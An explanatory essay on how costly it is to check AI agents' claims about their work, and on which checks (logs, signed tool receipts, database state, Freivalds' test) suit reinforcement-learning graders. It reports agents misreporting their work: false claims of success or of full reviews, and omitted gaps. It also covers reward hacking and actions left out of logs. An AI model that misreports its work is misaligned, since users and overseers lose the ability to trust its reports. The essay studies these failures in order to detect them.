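# What It Costs to Check an AI Agent's Claims, and Which Claims Training Should Check

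## Agent claims and the parts of a checking cost

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, like a command line, a web browser or a database, and then reports what it did. People give agents work they have no time to watch, such as repairing software, changing customers' bookings or reading a large set of files. The report is often the only account of the work that anyone reads. Checking whether it is true can take anywhere from a millisecond to an afternoon, depending on the claims in it.

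Take an invented case. An online shop's software keeps crashing, and one customer's order is stuck. The shop asks an agent to sort this out, and an hour later the agent writes:

> I ran the tests. The order was cancelled. This change fixed the crash. No other file uses the function I deleted. The backup can be restored.

To check "I ran the tests", someone looks for the test command in the log of the agent's actions. This takes almost no effort if the model cannot edit the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software around the model signs each log entry with a key that the model never receives. To check "The order was cancelled", someone only has to look at the order's row in the shop's database.

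"This change fixed the crash" is a claim about a cause, which a log alone can't verify. To check it, someone has to reliably reproduce the crash in the old version, apply only that change, and try again. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that added calls to create some missing database tables and wrongly assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine behind those calls discarded every instruction it received.

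A text search for other uses of the deleted function takes a second, but an empty result covers only the places searched. Some programs assemble a function's name while they run, so the name appears in no file. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) include a rule for their automated checker that an exploratory search without matches does not establish absence from material it never reached. The backup file can exist and have a plausible size but still fail halfway through a restore. Restoring it onto a spare machine and comparing the result with the original is the sure way to check, but this takes hours for a large database.

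### From report to reward

Each of the five sentences is a claim, meaning a statement in an agent's report that can be true or false. A check is any procedure that decides whether a claim is true. Most checks use either the transcript or the environment state as evidence. The transcript is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results that came back. The environment state is whatever exists when the agent stops, such as files, database rows and settings.

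The transcript may not match the state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls such a mismatch "false success" and found it in 616 of 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the state precedence over the transcript wherever both bear on a requirement, since an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. But a test run may leave nothing on disk, and then the transcript is the only evidence.

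Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support, so an unfaithful claim could still be true. By that standard, 162 of the 435 reports they sampled from real coding sessions (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. An agent can do plenty of real work and still make such a claim. In one session they describe, the agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done."

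This matters more during training than in any single conversation. Barber and Denain explain in an article for the research institute Epoch AI that in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final report, is called a rollout. Training makes the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely, including the way the model words its report.

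*EnvOpt* (2026) reproduces two rollouts of a task in which an agent had to deliver some audio clips and report accurately on the delivery. In both, the agent tried a route before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. The agent acknowledged the failure in one rollout but wrote in the other that it had delivered the clips. In both, it later obtained permission and delivered them by another route. Both rollouts earned full reward because the grader checked the final state but not what the agent had said along the way, so the reward did not favour the honest rollout.

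### Saying, doing and checking

Any claim has three costs: that of making it, of doing the work it describes, and of checking it.

An AI agent's claim costs almost nothing to make. OpenAI's prices for its model GPT-6 Astra start at 50 dollars per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at that price a ten-token claim costs about a twentieth of a cent. The price is the same whether the claim is true or false, and whether it is "the backup can be restored" or "I ran the tests".

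The effort needed to do the work varies enormously. Cancelling an order takes one database call, while a hard repair can take hours. The coding rollouts timed in *Dockerless* (2026) averaged 2,308 seconds, or about 38 minutes. The more tedious the work, the more effort an agent saves by only claiming to have done it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files small enough for the models to take in whole. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, and that as tasks get harder, completing them takes more effort "while merely claiming it remains cheap". They did not test that explanation, though it is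 consistent with how much the effort varies between tasks.

The cost of checking a claim has no fixed relation to the cost of doing the work. Reading a log entry takes far less time than running an hour of tests, while looking up an order's status takes about as much effort as cancelling the order. In the backup example, the agent has to perform a restore to find out whether it works, and so does anyone who doubts the agent's claim. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how hard something is to produce and how hard it is to judge. Agents often skip the checks needed to support their claims. *Soei* (2026), a study of logged coding work, found that 57.8% of the to-do items that an agent marked as completed after an edit had no check of any kind between the edit and the mark.

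### What goes into the cost of a check

Someone has to build a check before anyone can run it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the training environment industry, and several said that one task, including its grader, costs $200 to $2,000. A simulated website for the agent to work in costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Part of the expense comes from revising the grader, because models can usually exploit flaws in the first version. One founder spoke of "many many iterations".

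A build cost is paid once, so it spreads over every rollout that the check serves:

**cost per rollout = B / N + r**

The cost of checking one rollout is B/N + r, where B is the cost of building the check, N is the number of rollouts it is used on, and r is the cost of running it once. If a checker costs $5,000 to build and is used on 100,000 rollouts, building it adds 5 cents per rollout. If each run costs a tenth of a cent, the total is 5.1 cents per rollout.

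The cost per rollout depends heavily on N, which is easy to overestimate. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts at a task in each training run and five uses of the task over its lifetime, or 320 rollouts. A 5,000-dollar checker that works for only one task would then add almost 16 dollars to each rollout, about twice the 7.50 dollars of computing that they forecast for the rollout itself. The same checker would have to work for about 310 tasks to bring its cost down to 5 cents per rollout. A log lookup for "I ran the tests" can easily cover that many, because the same few lines of code work wherever an agent runs tests, whereas a script that compares a task's database with its one correct final form works only for that task. A claim that recurs in the same words across many tasks therefore has a big cost advantage, regardless of how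 hard it is to check.

The running cost depends mostly on who or what does the checking. Anthropic's guide sorts graders into code, models and people, from least to most expensive. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares tools for checking citations, puts rule-based tools at a fraction of a cent per entry and a single model call at cents. It puts a model that looks things up at two to five times as much again. Batch work can be cheaper. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that a model can judge a training step of up to 1,024 rollouts for about 1.80 dollars, or less than a fifth of a cent per rollout in a full step.

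Waiting is a separate part of the checking cost, and one form of it is machine time. A model judge in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) took 3.16 seconds per call, about 10,000 times as long as comparing an answer with the known correct one. Even much slower checks can be a small share of the time per rollout. The graders in *Dockerless* took 41 to 180 seconds, and even the slowest accounted for only 7.2% of the total time per rollout.

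The other form of waiting is waiting to see whether the claim holds, and faster computers do not shorten it. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden process broke it again about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent tried a test write, saw it succeed before the next break, and reported the fault as resolved. All 11 attempts failed the outcome checks. The test writes had really succeeded, but the agents checked only once and too early, and a grader that did the same could have passed them.

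Some checks do damage. Restoring a backup over the live database would erase every order placed since the backup was made, and testing a refund by issuing one moves real money. In training, the agent usually works in a simulated copy, so the damage mainly affects other checks. For example, a test that writes to the database changes what the next check will read. Sanayei and colleagues' checker has read-only access to the state and runs its own code in a scratch copy of the agent's files. This kind of isolation replaces the risk of damage with the expense of building the copy.

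Last, checks make mistakes. A false pass is a false claim that the check accepts; a false alarm is a true claim that it rejects. A strong check catches false claims that a weak check lets through, but it takes more resources to run. Even careful builders get both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues describe the case of SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs that tests grade automatically. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid solution. The screening produced a cleaned set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, but a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. For a person reading one report, a false pass is a single mistake, but in training it earns reward, and the model learns to repeat whatever produced it. This is how reward hacking starts, in which the model earns reward by satisfying the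 check without doing what the check's builders wanted to measure.

Some claims can no longer be settled by any check. Of the 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 56 stayed unresolved because the surviving records did not establish the state of the work at the time.

The formula above leaves out waiting, damage and error. They come in different units, and converting them to dollars would mean guessing how much a false pass harms a training run. A 5-cent check that accepts one in five false claims may well be worse than a 5-dollar check that accepts none.

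### Which evidence settles which claim

Sanayei and colleagues distinguish twelve types of evidence and tie each to a source that their checker must open before it accepts a claim. The table below is coarser but follows the same principle, sorting claims by what would settle them. The costs cover only running a check that already exists. They are rough order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements, and checks on a very large codebase or database will exceed them.

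| Claim | Evidence that settles it | Rough cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | The command and its output in the transcript | Milliseconds; far below a cent |
| "I read every file" | The transcript, set against the list of files | Milliseconds to seconds; far below a cent |
| "The order was cancelled" | The order's row in the database | Milliseconds to seconds; far below a cent |
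| "The tests pass" | A fresh run on the final version of the files | Seconds to an hour; up to about a dollar |
| "No other file uses the function" | A search of every place a use could be, plus a run of the program for uses that a text search misses | Seconds to minutes; up to a few cents |
| "The summary matches its source" | The source passage, read by a model or a person | Seconds and up to tens of cents with a model; minutes and dollars with a person |
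| "This change fixed the crash" | Repeated runs with and without the change | Minutes to hours; cents to dollars |
| "The repair will hold" | Observation for as long as the claim covers | Hours to weeks, mostly waiting |
| "The backup can be restored" | A full restore on a separate machine and a comparison with the original | Hours; dollars to hundreds of dollars |
| "The design is sound" | The judgement of an expert, or of several | Hours; tens to hundreds of dollars |

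## The generation-verification gap and where it reverses

Discussions of AI often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one, and for many puzzles it is. Solving a sudoku means trying digits and backing out of dead ends, but anyone can check a filled grid by looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example, which internet security depends on. Given only the product of two 1,000-digit primes, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second because it requires only one multiplication.

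### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication is an example of work that a checker can verify without redoing it. The product of two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, has n² entries. The ordinary method takes n multiplications per entry, or n³ in total, which is a billion when n = 1,000. Faster methods exist, but checking the product can take even less computation.

Suppose someone hands over a matrix C and claims that it is the product AB. The obvious check is to multiply A and B again and compare. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut in 1977, which Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes, describe in these steps:

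1. Toss a coin n times to get a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if steps 2 and 3 give the same list, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications. The test does this three times, so for n = 1,000 it needs 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

A correct C always passes, but a wrong one can pass by luck. Suppose the true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and C has 51 in place of 50. Multiplying by r adds up the columns where r has a one. If r is (1, 0), the test checks only the first column and misses the error. It also misses the error if r is (0, 0), but catches it if r is (0, 1) or (1, 1). The test therefore catches this error half the time.

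The check misses a wrong C at most half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Suppose we toss every coin except the one for column j. Row i of D times r is then a fixed number plus either zero or that non-zero entry, depending on the last coin. At most one of these two sums can be zero, so at least one of the last coin's two equally likely results reveals the error.

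After k repeats with fresh coin flips, the risk that a wrong product passes is at most 1/2^k. Twenty repeats take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to recompute the product, and leave a risk below one in a million. According to *INF 554 Lecture 1* (2014), another set of lecture notes, a cosmic ray is more likely to corrupt the computer's memory than a wrong product is to pass 100 repeats.

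This guarantee holds even if a cheat designed C carefully, as long as the cheat can't predict the coin flips. Someone who knows that r will be (1, 0) can put anything in the second column of C.

### Measuring the gap in language models

Researchers who study language models usually measure the gap by how much checking improves the answers, and don't count steps. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, have one model (the generator) write many answers to each question and a model (the verifier) score them. The two can be the same model. Answers with higher scores then get more weight or, in the simplest version, answers below a cut-off drop out. The gap is the gain in average quality:

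**gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)**

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier, and J is the expected quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 attempts right, then reviews them and keeps 50, of which 30 are right. The share of correct answers rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Keeping 50 at random would give a gap of about zero, and throwing out right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones would give a negative gap. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In this example that room is the 60 points between 40% and 100%, so the relative gap is 20/60, or a third.

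Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use a definition based on accuracy. The verifier sees n attempts at a question and picks one. The gap is positive if the pick is correct more often than a single attempt:

**accuracy of the pick from n attempts > accuracy of one attempt**

A verifier can meet this standard without looking at any reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers. If 40 of 100 attempts give the correct answer and the other 60 are spread across many wrong ones, the vote picks the correct answer. On two of three collections of maths problems, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to give the same final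 answer to almost every problem, which guarantees agreement. A gap that exists before training can therefore disappear once training rewards whatever the verifier accepts.

Neither definition accounts for the time or other resources that verification takes. A verifier that takes a day per answer can have a large gap and still be useless for checking 100,000 rollouts.

### When the gap vanishes

Song and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and often found no generation-verification gap. The smallest models solved some maths problems but gained nothing from reviewing their own answers under nearly every method of review. Checking a sudoku is easy in theory, but a model still has to be able to do it. On 288 small sudokus, Qwen-2 72B, the largest model in its family, raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its own answers, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing.

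On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size of Qwen-2. Song and colleagues argue that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so reviewing the answer adds no information. When they trained models on the models' own filtered maths answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. With a fixed verifier, the gap also shrank as the generator got stronger, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

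Newer models overtook these long ago, so the results are an outdated guide to what a model can check today. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) also challenges the trivia result. It separates the factual gap from the computational gap of puzzles like sudoku and from an aesthetic gap, where someone can recognise great writing without being able to produce it.

To study the generation-verification gap for facts, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could state a fact and whether it could judge a statement about it. In every family, models learned to judge the facts before they could state them, though stating usually caught up with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the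 invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time, but when asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia gap had already closed by the time Song and colleagues measured it, because the models had seen those facts often enough. That could be true of well-known facts, but Qwen-2 72B answered only 41% of the trivia questions correctly, so it had not mastered the whole set. A difference in method may matter more. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly gave them statements to judge. A model that is wrong about a fact may well make the same mistake when it reviews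 its answer, and so may an agent that rereads its own report.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then answered questions with the new version, but when asked to judge an answer, they accepted both the new version and the old one. A model that judges a report from memory could therefore accept a claim that used to be true.

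### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task easier to train AI on. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and many solutions can be checked at once. The check's results also closely track the solutions' real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

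As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because the popular benchmarks then leave out most of the tasks that could prove him wrong. The more modest claim, that fast and accurate checks give a model more to learn from during training, doesn't depend on benchmarks and is hard to dispute.

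Wei points out that checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a maths answer trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. In the cost formula, this means doing more work to build the check so that running it takes less.

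One of his examples of easy checking is less convincing. He writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but can't easily tell whether a stranger could get access to the private ones.

### Halting programs and piles of sand

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking a solution is easier than finding one because they generalize from a biased selection of problems. Their examples come from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they show only that checking is easier than solving for problems of that kind.

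His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. It is trivial to write one, such as a program that prints a single word and ends. But checking whether a given program halts can be impossible, because no procedure gives the right answer for every program.

Commenters replied that nobody has to accept every program. One compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can see that a twelve-inch pile is tall enough, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precision instruments and an agreed definition of "tall". The customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

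This works if the producer is trying to be clear. Another reply in the discussion said the difficulty comes from adversarial producers, which look for work that will fool the checker. Such a producer delivers a pile that looks twelve inches tall but isn't, rather than a borderline one that the customer can recognise and send back.

A commenter offered the semiprime, a number that is the product of exactly two primes, as a better example than halting. Anyone can make a huge one by multiplying two primes, but to confirm that a number is a semiprime, a checker would have to factor it. If the producer also hands over the two primes, the check becomes easy. The difficulty of checking can depend on what the producer has to hand over. Another commenter made the same point about halting, saying that the customer can demand a proof along with the program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

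The commenters also disagreed about security flaws. One argued that AI systems could help people check code by finding flaws, since a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Another answered that this doesn't establish that the code has no flaws left, which is what the customer wants to know. Both are right, because one demonstration can confirm a flaw, but showing that there are none requires ruling out every way of attacking the program. Sending the work back helps only if some short piece of evidence would settle the claim, and there may be no such evidence that a large program is free of flaws.

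### Saying against checking

The generation-verification gap is usually taken to be the difference in effort between doing a task and checking it. This is the right comparison when the agent's output contains everything the check needs. A sudoku grid of random digits takes no more effort to write down than a correct one, but a reader can find the repeats in seconds. If the agent writes only "I solved the sudoku", the reader has no grid to inspect.

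Most sentences in an agent's report are of this second kind, so the relevant comparison is between the effort of saying something and the effort of checking it. Two claims show how far this can differ from the usual comparison. *Dockerless* measured the times for the repair, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Claim | Doing the work | Checking the claim | Writing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
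| "The repair works" | 38 minutes on average | 41 to 180 seconds | About a second |
| "The backup can be restored" | Hours, for a trial restore | Hours, for another restore | About a second |

Checking the repair takes between 1/56 and 1/13 as long as doing it. This is a wide gap in the checker's favour by the usual comparison, which sets the time to check work against the time to do it. For the backup, there is no gap. But an agent needs only about a second to write a false claim that it did either task, and the checker then spends minutes or hours finding out. A person who checks a report with 50 such claims by hand soon falls behind.

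Nearly all claims take more computing to check than to write. The main exceptions are claims that a lookup can settle. Once someone has built the lookup, finding a test command in a log may take less computing than writing "I ran the tests".

The agent also chooses how to word its claims. Saying "I reviewed the files" after reading 19 out of 20 is the verbal equivalent of the 6.0000001-inch pile, and the reader doesn't know there is anything to measure. Even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, training that rewards whatever wording gets past the grader can favour misleading sentences, just as an adversary would.

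An agent that has done the work already has the evidence for it, just as someone who multiplied two primes already knows the factors. If the agent restored a backup, there is a record of the restore, and it can point to that record in a few more words. An agent that never ran the restore would have to forge the record or do the work.

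## Claims settled by looking up a log or stored state

Looking up an existing record takes fewer resources than any other way to check a claim. The checker extracts the claim from the agent's report, finds the log entry or stored value the claim is about, and compares the two.

Sanayei and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. After 51 logged events, the agent replies only that the report is updated, which implies that the report's figures are right. Criteria written beforehand make this claim precise enough to check. One is that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the user's account data. The checker finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the log entry where the agent retrieved the account data, so the criterion fails.

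Once a program has both numbers, comparing them takes far less than a millisecond. Finding them takes most of the time and money. Sanayei and colleagues' checker uses a language model to decide where to look, and in one of their tests each case took about 30 seconds and cost about 21 cents. A lookup takes milliseconds only if someone has fixed the location in advance. That is easy for "The order was cancelled", because every order's status is in the same column of the same table.

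### How a tool receipt works

A language model doesn't run tools itself. It writes a request, and the software around it, called the runtime, carries out the call. In the design that Abhinaba Basu proposes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the runtime also writes a receipt for every call. The receipt holds:

- an identifier and the name of the tool
- a hash of the input and a hash of the output (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes)
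- the number of results
- a few facts from the output, such as an email's sender and subject
- the time and duration of the call
- a signature

The runtime computes the signature from a secret key and several of the receipt's other fields. The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but never the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for an inbox search it didn't run, though it can still write that it ran one. Basu writes that the signature protects the number of results, but his formula leaves out both that number and the extracted facts. A careful checker would recompute both from the output, whose hash the signature does cover.

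The model has to tag each factual claim in its report with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on. Basu takes the kinds from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. The check depends on the kind:

- **Direct output**, such as "Alice sent you 3 emails". The checker verifies the signature and compares the number and the sender with the receipt.
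- **Inference**, such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline". The checker confirms only that the premises exist, in this case that there are emails from Alice. Whether she is worried stays open.
- **Absence**, such as "No emails matched". The receipt must show zero results.
- **A cited source**, such as "according to Reuters". The receipts must show that the agent fetched a page from Reuters.

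A claim with no evidence behind it gets a flag that says nobody can verify it.

### How many errors the receipts caught

Basu tested the system on 1,800 agent responses in four languages, including 600 clean responses and 200 with each type of error. He inserted the errors himself, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", so the results don't show how often agents make such errors or how well receipts catch the ones they make on their own.

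| Inserted error | What exposes it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | No such receipt | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | The number of results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | The facts on the receipt | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | The number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as fact | The model's own tag and the facts on the receipt | 82.3% |
| An invented source | No record of a fetch, or a new attempt to fetch the page | 78.4% |

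The system raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Fetching cited pages again takes another 200 to 500 milliseconds. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The first row is below 100%, which is odd because comparing claims with receipts should catch every invented call. The misses probably come from the first step, extracting the claim. Models followed the tagging instructions in only 85% to 92% of responses. The checker also misread some large numbers in Chinese, which groups them by ten thousands.

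Another weakness of the tags is that the model being checked writes them. A model that labelled every inference as direct output could pass the inference check, but not the checks on calls and counts. Receipts also miss a misleading paraphrase that leaves every number and name intact.

### Counting the files an agent opened

Smyth and colleagues studied false claims that agents made on their own rather than ones someone had inserted. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proof files, and a plan drawn from 519 documents about a software team's work. They ran twelve models 20 times on each task. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused three of the tasks.

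To find out which files an agent had opened, they listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file, then counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines showed up in the output of a tool call. This only requires counting over the transcript and needs no model. It is also very lenient, since a text search that returns one unique line is enough. Even by this standard, about two-thirds of the runs were incomplete.

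Smyth and colleagues used a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to determine what the agent claimed, which the count doesn't show. Agents describe the scope of a review in too many ways for a fixed rule, so the judge was given the final report and the list of touched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in the rest it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. The misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

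A lookup that starts from a claim can miss what a report omits. Grok-4.6 left files untouched in 82 runs. It falsely claimed a full review in only 8 of them, but in 54 it didn't mention that it had skipped files. A checker that tests each sentence of such a report may find every one true. To catch the omission, it has to compare the log with the task, which asked for all the files.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reports success while it fails. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it touched every file. Agents missed the most, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. The difference comes largely from how much the agents read, not from the false claim itself. They reported 83.2% of the defects when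 they had seen all the relevant lines and almost none otherwise.

A stricter count, of unique lines read, would have been just as easy. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines, so "I read every file" would overstate what they did. But even a complete count shows only that the text reached the model, not that the model checked it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, in some runs it approved the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line, but its reports restated the flawed step in its correct form.

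The log also has to cover any subagents that an agent gives part of its work to. Subagents keep their own records, which Smyth and colleagues merged before counting. In a separate experiment with six models, they compared runs that had to use subagents with runs that were not allowed to. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%. Fewer reviews were incomplete, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

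These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and interconnected, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Comparing the report with the database

Stored state is better evidence than the log for a claim about a result. Advani used stored state to measure false success in two collections of agent runs. A false success is a claim of completion that the stored state contradicts.

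In the first, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program compared the final database with the one the task called for, and text patterns such as "has been cancelled" or "all set" identified claims of completion. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because he had just one such set of tasks.

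His method compares a claim about one action with the result of the whole task, so it can count a true claim as false. If an agent cancels an order but doesn't issue the refund, it has failed the task, but its claim "Your order has been cancelled" is true. Some of the false successes may therefore contain no false sentence. There are probably not many of these, since a person who read the full records of 100 false successes confirmed the label for 92. Checking the claim against the order's own row would avoid the problem.

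In the second collection, AppWorld, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and tests check the apps' stored data. Both the claim and the truth are in fixed places, so the check can take little work and nobody has to interpret any text. Of the 1,879 failed attempts with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success" in the field. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never wrote anything but "success". The percentage is therefore weak evidence about current agents.

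Checking the database is much more reliable than reading the conversation. When Advani gave model judges the customer-service conversations, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

A database comparison can also settle some claims about what an agent did *not* do. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) save a copy of a website's data before and after each run and list everything the agent created, changed or deleted. One task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. The agent passes only if the list contains those five changes and no change to any other message. The claim "I changed nothing else" is usually hard to check, but here one comparison is enough because the two copies contain everything that could have changed on the site.

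### Evidence of a call and evidence of its effect

Yin and colleagues ran 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website, once normally and once with interference. In one task, an agent has to return an item to a shop. It submits the return, but the interfering software intercepts the request and sends back a forged success response, so the request never reaches the shop's server and the order doesn't change. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the normal version of this task. In the version with interference, it declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status.

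A log of the run would contain the real request and the success response the agent received. A tool receipt would also be valid, because the runtime did make the call and get that response. Basu makes the same point about tools that return wrong data, where the receipt is genuine even though the data is wrong. The log entry therefore proves that the call was made, which supports "I submitted the return", but checking "The return is registered" requires looking up the order's row in the database.

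Forged responses of this kind appeared in 504 runs by six agents, and 70% of those runs failed. Some would have failed anyway, since the agents also failed many of the normal versions of the tasks. Across all kinds of interference, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had in fact failed, depending on the model. The agents had instructions to verify that the task was complete before they reported.

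The forgery is artificial, but in ordinary work a call can also succeed and do nothing, as with the missing database tables that Yang and colleagues describe.

A checker with the full log can make the same mistake as the agent. Sanayei and colleagues tested several checkers on runs in which an action silently failed to change the state. They scored each checker by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of sound runs. Two model-based checkers that had the whole log scored −0.10 and −0.20, which means they flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones. Sanayei and colleagues' own checker, which compares the log with the state, scored a perfect 1.00. A checker that only compared the state before and after also scored 1.00 on these runs, but it scored just 0.08 across all types of fault, many of which leave traces only in the log.

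The remedy is to read the state again after the action. An agent that has added an item to a cart can fetch the cart and check whether the item is there. A grader should read the database directly, because a website can also return outdated data, which was one kind of interference Yin and colleagues used. Their scoring software has its own access to the data, protected by a secret the agent never receives.

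Stored state has a similar limitation. A row marked "refunded" proves only what the shop's database contains, so checking that the money reached the customer requires a record from the bank.

### Actions missing from the log

A signature shows that nobody altered a log entry, but not that the log records every action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which an agent's signed log passes every test and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which all outgoing mail passes through, lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

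Checking "I emailed the lawyer" takes one log entry, preferably backed by the gateway's record. Checking "A person approved every email I sent" takes a record that would reveal any unapproved email, and a log controlled by the agent's side can't serve as that record. Zhao proves this with two histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so no procedure that reads only the log can tell them apart. A single unapproved email refutes the claim, but confirming the claim takes a second record that the agent doesn't write.

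Zhao also cites an experiment on a log that the software running an agent kept about itself. The log used a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that later edits can be detected. The chain revealed none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

The builders of a training environment usually control both the runtime and the database, so they can keep the second record themselves. Gaps remain when a single logged action does many things. If an agent runs a script that sends 40 emails, the log of its tool calls may show only one command.

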